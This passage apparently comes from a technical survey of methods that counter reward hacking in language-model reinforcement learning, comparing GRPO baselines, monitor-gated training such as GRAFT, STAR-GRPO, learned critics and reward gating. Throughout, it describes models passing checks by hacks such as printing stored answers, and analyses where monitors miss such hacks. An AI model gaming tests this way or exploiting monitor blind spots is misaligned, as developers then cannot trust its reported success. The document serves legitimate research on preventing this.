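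None of these comparisons tests the baseline alone. The version without routing doesn't use the monitor, so it also returns to the ordinary group mean as its baseline, and either change could explain the 22%. Another experiment in the same paper shows that routing can work without any baseline. Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned by plain imitation on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks. When a prompt then told the model to hack, the GRAFT version hacked on none of 99 tasks, compared with roughly 80% for the version without routing. This experiment used one seed per method.

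GRAFT has several weaknesses, which Ward and colleagues describe:

- It often does worse at the intended task than a reward penalty does. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters, so the deletion of FORGET may remove useful skills.
- If the model comes to produce only hacks, no honest rollouts remain to learn from. A penalty can restore some of them, but GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged.
- What FORGET learns from detected hacks may not carry over to undetected ones. In one toy arithmetic environment, exchanging the detectable and undetectable hacks left a model that hacked about 60% of the time.
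- Without anchor training, performance fell to near zero in two of six toy environments and below the starting model in a third.

### STAR-GRPO: discounting doubtful rewards

A monitor's yes-or-no flag forces the code to count a reward fully or not at all. STAR-GRPO, from Tian and colleagues, gives each rollout a weight between 0 and 1 instead. It scores every rollout twice, once with the usual training score and once with a second score that serves as a check. If the training score is much higher than the second one, the reward is doubtful and the weight falls:

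$$w_i = \exp\!\big(-\lambda \max(0,\; S_i - q)\big),$$

where $S_i$ is the standardised gap between the scores, $q$ is the gap that the method tolerates, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weight falls beyond it. In a medical experiment with scores between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.16 left the weight at 1, a gap of 0.2 reduced it to 0.49, and a gap of 0.3 to 0.07.

The weights enter the calculation before the baseline. STAR-GRPO fits a weighted centre $\mu$ of the group's rewards by a method that limits the pull of extreme values. The advantage is then

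$$A_i = \bar w\, \frac{w_i}{\nu}\, \varphi_i, \qquad \nu = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j w_j^2},$$

where $\bar w$ is the group's average weight and $\varphi_i$ is the scaled distance of the reward from $\mu$, compressed to lie between −1 and 1. Since $\bar w$ cannot exceed $\nu$, the advantage is never larger in size than $w_i$. In a group with one hack among seven honest failures, a weight of 0.1 on the hack limits each failure's advantage to 0.014 in size, instead of the −0.38 that remains when the discount comes after the baseline.

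STAR-GRPO thus downweights suspected hacks in both the mean and the update instead of leaving them out entirely. Suppose the six hacks in the group above each have a weight of 0.1 and the honest rollouts each have a weight of 1. An ordinary weighted mean, used here in place of the robust fit, would be 0.62 instead of 0.875. The factor in front of $\varphi_i$ would be 0.64 for the honest rollouts and 0.064 for the hacks. The model therefore also learns more slowly from honest rollouts in a group with many suspected hacks. Halving every weight in a group halves every advantage, and the method skips groups whose total weight is too low.

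Tian and colleagues tested the method on two problems. In one, Llama-3.2-1B and the reward model used different tokenizers, so the same token ID could stand for different text in each. The usual score came from passing Llama's token IDs straight to the reward model, and the second score came from converting the response to text first. GRPO trained on the usual score, which rose from −1.9 to 9.6, and its responses soon reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. STAR-GRPO trained on the second score, which rose from 3.1 to 4.9.

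But ordinary GRPO also did well when it trained on the text score:

| Trained on the text score | Gain in text score | Response length late in training |
|---|---|---|
| STAR-GRPO | 1.8 | 1,881 tokens |
| Ordinary GRPO | 3.2 | 372 tokens |

This result shows that training on a better score can avoid the exploit without any change to the baseline. It does not show that the weights did harm, because each method had only one run and the two runs averaged the loss over tokens differently. The average weight in the STAR-GRPO run also stayed above 0.98, so most rewards counted almost fully.

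The medical experiment is a better test because both methods trained on the same score. GPT-4o-mini graded Qwen3-4B's answers against a list of criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite provided the second score without seeing the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results and took no part in training.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
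| Gap between the two | 0.294 | 0.232 |
| Share of criteria that the grader credited and the judge did not | 0.246 | 0.220 |

The weights were active here, typically between 0.7 and 0.9. STAR-GRPO earned a slightly lower training score and a higher independent score, as expected from less reward hacking. Either smaller advantages or cleaner baselines could explain this result. Comparing STAR-GRPO with a version that applies the same weights only after computing the baseline would help separate the two explanations.

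### What labelling errors do

Monitors miss some hacks and flag some honest work. Either mistake can change the average update if the code leaves flagged rollouts out of both the mean and the update, but not if flagged rollouts stay in the update and every rollout has a valid baseline. The table shows this for the group of six hacks, one honest success and one honest failure.

| What the monitor flags | Baseline | Honest success | Honest failure | Each missed hack |
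|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six hacks | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | none missed |
| Five hacks | 0.67 | +0.33 | −0.67 | +0.33 |
| Three hacks | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| All six hacks and the honest success | 0 | no update | 0 | none missed |

A missed hack raises the baseline, and the model also learns from it directly. Missing one hack out of six removes a third of the honest success's advantage.

Leaving flagged hacks out of the baseline strengthens the direct reinforcement of any hack that was missed. Suppose a group has five flagged hacks, one missed hack and two honest failures. The missed hack's advantage is +0.25 with the ordinary mean of 0.75, but +0.67 with the unflagged mean of 0.33. Ward and colleagues suggest that undetected hacks have a smaller advantage when the model already earns the reward through detected ones. GRAFT's baseline removes this reduction from the advantages that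 train the RETAIN adapter.

Flagging an honest success by mistake lowers the baseline. In a group with four flagged hacks, two honest successes and two honest failures, the baseline is 0.5. If the monitor also flags one of the successes, the baseline falls to 0.33. The remaining success then gets +0.67 instead of +0.5, and the failures get −0.33 instead of −0.5. The larger advantage only partly makes up for the lost example. Flagging an honest failure by mistake raises the baseline, which reduces the advantage of every honest success.

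In the late state of the three-outcome policy, missed hacks do more damage than false alarms. If the monitor misses hacks at random and makes no other mistakes, honest successes become more common only if it misses fewer than about 18% of hacks. If it catches every hack but also flags half of the honest successes, the log-probability of honest successes still rises, at a rate of 0.033 instead of 0.05. Giving flagged hacks a reward of 0 tolerates more missed hacks, because it discourages the ones the monitor catches. Honest successes then become more common if the monitor misses fewer than about 76% of hacks.

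These limits assume that misses are random. Training can average out some random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes experiments that corrupted the rewards of Qwen3 8B on coding problems. Late in training, error rates of up to 20% changed the average reward by less than one percentage point, and an error rate of 30% changed it by about two. The experiments corrupted rewards rather than hack labels, and they did not establish robustness to persistent biases. A monitor that always misses the same kind of hack has such a bias, and the model can learn that hack consistently.

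A monitor's errors may also cluster within a group. If a monitor misses each hack independently with probability 20%, it misses all six hacks in a group about 0.006% of the time. If it instead misses either all or none of the hacks on a prompt, it misses all six in 20% of groups, and those groups have no protection. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that earlier models of reward errors assume independence and tests that assumption on 24,998 real groups of eight.

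In the six toy environments, Ward and colleagues varied the share of detectable hacks that their monitor flagged, from all down to one in ten. GRAFT led to less hacking than reward penalties at every level, and it often reduced hacking considerably even when the monitor flagged only one in ten. It also often performed worse on the intended task.

### Why the labels need information beyond the reward

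Moya and colleagues prove that no method of finding hacks from the training data alone can be guaranteed to work in general, because the training record looks the same whether or not some accepted responses are hacks. A developer without a monitor therefore has no general guarantee of finding hacks by, for example, looking for unusual patterns of reward.

A monitor with only this record therefore raises the alarm equally often in both cases. Even given that some accepted responses are hacks, it cannot reliably identify which ones. For any accepted response, the true labels could be such that the monitor is wrong at least half the time. No correction based on the record can guarantee that hacks become less likely without also reducing correct responses.

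The proof of the last two results swaps which responses are labeled correct and which are labeled hacks. Suppose some accepted programs sort their input and others print stored answers. The developer might want sorting, which makes printing the hack, or the reverse. The checker accepts both kinds of program either way, so training produces the same record. A correction that makes printing less likely therefore reduces hacks in the first case and correct responses in the second.

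This applies to every rule that sets baselines from rewards alone. Such a rule may work on a particular task, but it cannot guarantee a shift from hacks to honest successes. A penalty for moving away from a reference model cannot guarantee this shift either, because it limits how far the probability of hacking can move but not in which direction.

Knowledge about the task can rule out one of the two worlds. GRAFT's monitor relies on such knowledge, because its designers decided which edits count as hacks. STAR-GRPO gets its extra information from the second score. But Tian and colleagues prove that if an exploit raises both scores by the same amount, the gap between them does not change, so no test based on the gap can detect it.

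Moya and colleagues get the extra information from the audits described earlier. Let $g$ be the gradient of the pass rate and $\nabla \pi_H$ the gradient of the probability of hacking. Their correction adds

$$u = -\lambda \left( \nabla \pi_H - \frac{g^\top \nabla \pi_H}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g \right)$$

to the ordinary update, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Without the second term in the brackets, this would be the same as lowering the reward of every hack by $\lambda$. The second term removes the part of the correction that would change the pass rate, so any probability it takes from hacks goes to correct responses.

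The table applies the correction to the late state of the three-outcome policy. The entries are rates of change in probability, not log-probability.

| Correction | Pass rate | Hacks | Honest successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.015 | +0.019 | −0.005 |
| Audit correction, $\lambda = 1$ | +0.015 | +0.006 | +0.009 |
| Audit correction, $\lambda = 2$ | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.022 |
| Hack reward lowered from 1 to 0 | −0.005 | −0.019 | +0.015 |

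Honest successes start to grow once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.35, and hacks start to decline at about 1.46. Lowering the reward reduces hacks at a smaller $\lambda$ but also lowers the pass rate. The second term can matter more when behaviours share weights. In Moya and colleagues' simulations with a small neural network, the correction without this term at first made both hacks and correct responses less likely, while the full correction made hacks less likely and correct responses more likely. In their language-model experiment, described earlier, both versions ended with mostly correct answers.

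Their guarantee assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every hack the policy can produce. Partial audits can be enough if the direction they give still points away from hacking in general, but a direction that works early in training may weaken or reverse as the policy changes. With few audits, the estimate is also noisy, so individual corrections may fail to oppose hacking. The checker must also accept every correct answer. If it rejects some, the correction can reduce hacks while total correctness falls, because the rejected correct answers may become rarer faster than the accepted ones become more common.

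## Replacing the group mean with a threshold, a shift or a learned critic

A developer without a monitor can still change the baseline using only the rewards and the text of the rollouts. The partial-credit group from earlier is a useful test of such methods. Its four hacks score 1, and its four honest programs score 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The group mean is 0.7, so even the better honest programs get an advantage of −0.1.

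### Floors and ceilings

CoRPO puts a floor under the group mean:

$$b = \max(R_{\min},\, \bar r),$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward that counts as correct. The floor addresses a different problem from hacking. When a whole group does badly, a failed attempt can beat the group mean and get a positive advantage. In one example from *CoRPO*, the model had to judge which of two programs was correct and chose the wrong one. Its reward was −1 and the group mean was −1.125, so GRPO gave the wrong answer an advantage of +0.125. A floor of 0 changes this to −1. Failures with a positive advantage made up 18% of one batch from early in GRPO training.

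In the partial-credit group, a floor of 0.5 has no effect because the hacks have already raised the mean to 0.7. If the honest programs average 0.4, this floor stops raising the baseline once hacks make up more than a sixth of the group. A floor of 0.8 would lower the advantage of the better honest programs from −0.1 to −0.2. A floor can only raise the baseline, so it can never raise an honest rollout's advantage. It also doesn't guarantee protection against hacks, because a successful hack scores above the threshold.

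A floor on the baseline reduces the advantage of a hack that is the only one in its group. If one hack scores 1 and seven honest failures score 0, a floor of 0.5 lowers the hack's advantage from +0.875 to +0.5. But it also lowers each honest failure's advantage from −0.125 to −0.5.

The experiments in *CoRPO* trained Qwen3-8B to judge solutions to either coding or mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts.

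| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO did about 1.5 points worse on the subject it trained on and slightly better on the other. As rewards improved during training, the share of rollouts scored against the ordinary group mean rose from about 30% to 80%. Hacks would make that share rise faster.

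Capping the baseline at 0.5, $b = \min(0.5, \bar r)$, would give the better honest programs an advantage of +0.1. This is an illustration, and none of these papers tested it. The cap would also raise each hack's advantage from +0.3 to +0.5, so hacks would still be 0.4 ahead of the better honest programs.

To see the average effect, suppose a softmax policy produces hacks half the time and each of the two kinds of honest program a quarter of the time. The last four columns show how each kind of rollout changes the log-probability of the better honest program.

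| Baseline | Hack's advantage | Better honest program's advantage | From better honest programs | From hacks | From weaker honest programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ceiling) | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.0219 | −0.0938 | +0.0094 | −0.0625 |
| 0.7 (group mean) | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.0219 | −0.0562 | +0.0156 | −0.0625 |
| 0.8 (floor) | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.0438 | −0.0375 | +0.0188 | −0.0625 |

The better honest program becomes less likely at the same rate in all three rows, even where its advantage is positive. If hacks earned a reward of 0.2 instead of 1, that program's log-probability would rise at a rate of 0.0875.

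### Constant shifts

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, explain this cancellation by treating successes and failures as two opposing pushes. With pass-or-fail rewards and a baseline $b$, each success has a weight of $1-b$ and each failure a weight of $b$. Multiplying by how often each occurs gives the positive mass $p(1-b)$ and the negative mass $(1-p)\,b$, where $p$ is the pass rate. The average update is

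$$p(1-b)\,\bar s_+ - (1-p)\,b\,\bar s_-,$$

with $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ now standing for the average log-probability gradients of all the policy's passing and failing outputs. The gradients of all outputs together average to zero, so $(1-p)\,\bar s_- = -p\,\bar s_+$. Substituting this gives

$$p(1-b)\,\bar s_+ + p\,b\,\bar s_+ = p\,\bar s_+,$$

and $b$ disappears. In the late state of the three-outcome policy, where 90% of rollouts pass, a baseline of 0.9 gives both masses a value of 0.09. A baseline of 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.05. The stronger push towards passing outputs exactly offsets the weaker push away from failing ones.

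Subtracting 0.2 from the group mean therefore gives the better honest programs a positive advantage without changing the expected on-policy gradient. In the partial-credit group, this shift gives the same advantages as the ceiling. In a group with no hacks and a mean of 0.4, the ceiling would leave the baseline at 0.4, while the shift would lower it to 0.2. AsymRE also lowers the baseline by a constant, but for off-policy data, where doing so changes the expected gradient.

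Baselines with the same expected gradient can still produce different models. When Decugis and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems, single-attempt accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6 was 29.4% without a baseline and 37.4% with the group mean. Their rollouts could be up to 30 steps old, so off-policy effects may account for part of the difference.

The optimiser may also contribute. Through the softmax function, a group's advantages slightly lower the probability of every token the group never sampled if they add up to a positive total, and slightly raise it if the total is negative. With plain gradient descent, the change is tiny for rare tokens. Adam rescales the step for each weight, and Decugis and colleagues calculate that this makes all unsampled tokens move by about the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of the total.

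One experiment tested the balance between successes and failures by dividing negative advantages by a constant $\delta$. Values above 1, which give failures less weight, made the policy's entropy collapse, while values below 1 raised it. With $\delta = 0.5$, accuracy fell from 37.4% to 35.7% on LiveCodeBench v6 but rose from 37.9% to 43.1% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

They did not study hacks, but the mechanism suggests that lowering the baseline is risky. In the partial-credit group, the advantages add up to +1.6 under the ceiling of 0.5 and −0.8 under the floor of 0.8. The ceiling would therefore tend to narrow the policy around what it already samples most, which here is hacking, while the floor would keep the policy sampling rarer behaviour for longer. This agrees with Chung and colleagues' results on early commitment.

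FADE, the method they propose, adjusts $\delta$ to the policy's entropy and multiplies every advantage in a group by

$$(1-\bar r)^{\alpha-1}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p},$$

where $\hat p$ is a running average of the pass rate. This concentrates training on prompts whose pass rate is close to the current average. It raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6 to 40.7%. But the pass rate includes hacks. If hacking pushed $\hat p$ to 0.9, a group with seven passes out of eight would get a multiplier about 3.4 times that of a group with four. FADE would then give extra weight to prompts on which the model mostly hacks.

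Kim's MC-GRPO replaces the mean with the median, which a lone hack affects little. With one hack and seven honest failures, the median is 0, so the failures get zero advantage instead of −0.125, though the hack gets +1. In the partial-credit group, however, the median is 0.8, which is worse for honest programs than the mean. In the group of six hacks, one honest success and one honest failure, the median is 1, so only the honest failure gets a non-zero advantage, which is −1.

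### How PPO's critic sets a baseline for each token

The prediction of PPO's critic changes during a rollout, so each token can have a different baseline. When the reward comes only at the end, the calculation works as follows:

1. Before each token $t$, the critic produces an estimate $V_t$ of the final reward.
2. After the rollout ends with reward $R$, the algorithm calculates how much the estimate changed at each token, $\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$. For the last token $T$, it uses $\delta_T = R - V_T$.
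3. Each token's advantage adds up this change and all later ones, discounted by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1: $A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \cdots$
4. The algorithm updates the policy with these advantages and trains the critic to predict the rewards more accurately.

With $\lambda = 1$, the changes add up to $A_t = R - V_t$. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, point out that the advantages of neighbouring tokens then differ by the change in the critic's estimate:

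$$A_t - A_{t+1} = V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

A token that makes success more likely therefore gets a larger advantage than the token after it.

At the prompt, a perfect critic behaves like the group mean. In the three-outcome policy, the critic's estimate rises from 0.4 in the early state to 0.9 in the late state as hacks become common. The first token of an honest success therefore gets an advantage of +0.6 in the early state and +0.1 in the late state.

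After that, the two baselines diverge. Suppose a policy has the same mix of outcomes as the partial-credit group, and one early token determines whether the program will print stored answers or do the task. The estimate is 0.7 before that token. It rises to 1 if the model begins a hack and falls to 0.4, the honest average, if it begins an honest attempt. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantages are:

| Rollout | Group mean, all tokens | Critic, up to and including the deciding token | Critic, later tokens |
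|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Better honest program | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Weaker honest program | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

After the deciding token, a perfect critic compares honest programs only with each other, as separate baselines do. At the deciding token, it still rewards the choice to hack, and an honest start gets −0.3 on average. A critic can place credit on the tokens that began the hack, but it does not remove the incentive to hack, because its estimate, like any valid baseline, leaves the average policy gradient unchanged.

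### How accurate real critics are

Measurements on reasoning tasks suggest that real critics stay much closer to the group mean than this. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected about 5,000 unfinished solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems. They estimated the true value of each by having the model complete it 20 times. The group mean was off by 0.164 on average. A critic with $\lambda = 1$ was off by 0.161 on problems it had not seen and 0.152 on problems it had trained on. Its estimates were nearly identical to the group mean. If a critic stayed at 0.7 throughout the partial-credit rollouts, the better honest programs would get −0.1 on every token, just as in GRPO.

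*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls the same problem "value flattening". The true chance of success can change sharply from one reasoning step to the next while the critic's estimate barely moves. Wang, Li and colleagues found that critics often get the direction of the change wrong too. In one solution, a false claim lowered the chance of success by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. Over a training run, the share of changes whose direction the critic got right fell from 50.34% to 45.91%, about what guessing would give.

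TPPO, a learned critic, builds each estimate by adding up token-by-token changes. With the policy held fixed, it got the sign of individual changes right 52.71% of the time, compared with 50.70% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. Although this is only slightly better than chance, PPO with this critic scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher in mathematics on two Qwen3 models.

The value of $\lambda$ matters when the critic's estimate never changes, because only the last token then has a non-zero $\delta$, and a token $k$ places earlier gets $\lambda^k$ of it. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token that began a hack 100 tokens before the end would get only 0.6% of the credit. With $\lambda = 1$, every token in the rollout would get full credit.

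Critics may also make errors that depend on how likely success is. *Start Classifying* (2026) reports that the usual critic, trained on squared error, overestimates partial solutions that will probably fail, which reduces the positive advantage of the few that succeed. Honest attempts at hard problems are often unlikely to succeed, so this error can affect them. *VinePPO* (2024) found that the critic's errors grew as the reasoning went on. It suggests that the critic memorises the opening steps, which resemble its training data, and generalises poorly to the more varied later ones.

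None of these studies measured critics on hacks, which may be easier to recognise than mathematical mistakes. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a critic's mid-solution estimates classified the meaning of the text more than they checked its correctness. A critic could plausibly learn that attempts that open the test file usually earn full marks. But the same paper found that estimates rose when the model verified a conclusion, not at the earlier steps that led to it. If hacks follow this pattern, the estimate may jump only when the stored answers appear in the program, well after the model has settled on using them.

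A critic must also keep up with the policy. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes critic training as a tracking problem, since each policy update changes both the critic's input text and the reward it should predict. If hacking spreads quickly and the true expected reward reaches 0.9 while the critic still predicts 0.4, hacks and honest successes both get an advantage of +0.6 at the first token instead of +0.1.

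With $\lambda = 1$, this lag has the same effect as lowering the baseline. It leaves the average on-policy gradient unchanged but may encourage the model to commit to hacking early. Decugis and colleagues describe critic error as a "hidden sign bias" and similarly say that underestimates drive entropy collapse. With $\lambda$ below 1, the critic's later estimates partly replace the final reward, so its errors can also change the average direction of the update.

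High-scoring hacks may make these errors larger when a learned reward model has no upper limit on its scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that very large rewards made it harder for the critic to learn. It suggests this is because large rewards increase the variance of what the critic has to predict, and it recommends bounded rewards.

### Discounting advantages with a fragile sign

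Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), the method from Ono and colleagues, keeps the group mean but changes the advantages that depend most on small errors in a learned reward model. Such a model usually calculates a list of features $h_j$ for each response, then combines them into a score with a final set of weights. Ono and colleagues calculate how far these weights would have to move to reverse the sign of a response's advantage:

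$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert},$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list. The method then multiplies the advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of error to guard against. This moves each advantage towards zero by $\varepsilon \lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert$, and past zero if the advantage is smaller than that.

Suppose a reward model had produced the scores in the partial-credit group, with every response at a distance of 1 from the average features. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the better honest programs change from −0.1 to +0.05, the hacks from +0.3 to +0.15, and the weaker honest programs from −0.5 to −0.35. Unlike a shift, this narrows the gap between hacks and the better honest programs from 0.4 to 0.1. But a hack with a large advantage also has a large $\Delta_j$, unless its features are unusual for the group, so the method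 treats a large scoring error as fairly reliable.

Ono and colleagues trained models on summaries and general instructions with a small reward model, and used a stronger model as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

| Task and model | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
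| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9% | 66.0% | 78.3% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9% | 48.6% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3% | 50.8% | 48.6% |

On the instruction tasks, the two models scored 37.8% and 47.9% before reinforcement learning. Dr. GRPO lowered both scores, while SignCert-PO raised them. SignCert-PO still needed a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and quality collapsed under both methods when that penalty was very small. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that one large scoring error can shift the group mean and reverse the signs of other responses' advantages. SignCert-PO does not correct the mean for such errors.

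### Making extra rewards depend on a trusted one

When training combines several rewards, a developer can prevent some hacks by changing how the rewards combine. Li, Woo and colleagues, whose models learned to give short wrong answers, propose Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). It chooses one reward as the anchor and pays the others only when a response satisfies the anchor:

$$R = R_{\text{anchor}} \cdot \frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

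Here $R_k$ are the other rewards and $\lambda_k$ their weights. If correctness is the anchor and brevity, with a weight of 1, is the only other reward, a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and any wrong answer earns 0.

This changes the baseline as well, because short wrong answers no longer raise the group mean. In a group of six short wrong answers, one long correct answer and one long wrong answer, rewarding the average of correctness and brevity gives a group mean of 0.4375. The correct answer then gets an advantage of +0.0625, the same as each short wrong answer. Under TAG, the mean is 0.0625, so the correct answer gets +0.4375 and each wrong answer gets −0.0625.

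Li, Woo and colleagues choose the anchor by training a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and measuring how far its outputs move from the original model's. They pick the reward that causes the least movement per token, on the theory that an exploitable reward pushes the model towards behaviour it rarely showed before. This method selected the correctness reward in every setting they tried.

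The next table shows the share of held-out problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of four attempts. Two of the extra rewards are deliberate loopholes, one for negative answers and one for programs that exit almost immediately.

| Extra reward | Correctness only | Equal average | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short mathematics answer | 63.4% | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Negative mathematics answer | 63.4% | 4.1% | 63.2% |
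| Fast program | 59.3% | 35.0% | 59.5% |
| Program that exits almost at once | 59.3% | 10.8% | 58.5% |

With the brevity reward, TAG also shortened answers by 44% compared with training on correctness alone.

Giving the extra reward a small weight was not a reliable substitute. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 for negative answers eventually led to nearly 100% negative answers, although a weight of 0.1 avoided this on Qwen3-4B. Li, Woo and colleagues trace the problem to division by the standard deviation. If a group contains no correct answers, the extra reward is the only difference between rollouts, and the division cancels its small weight. Dr. GRPO, which removes the division, also collapsed when the two rewards had equal weights.

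TAG depends on an anchor that the model cannot easily exploit, and Li, Woo and colleagues note that a reward can move little during the trial runs and still be easy to exploit. In the partial-credit group, the test score is the only reward, so it would be the anchor. The formula would then leave the test score unchanged, the hacks would still earn 1, and the group mean would stay at 0.7.
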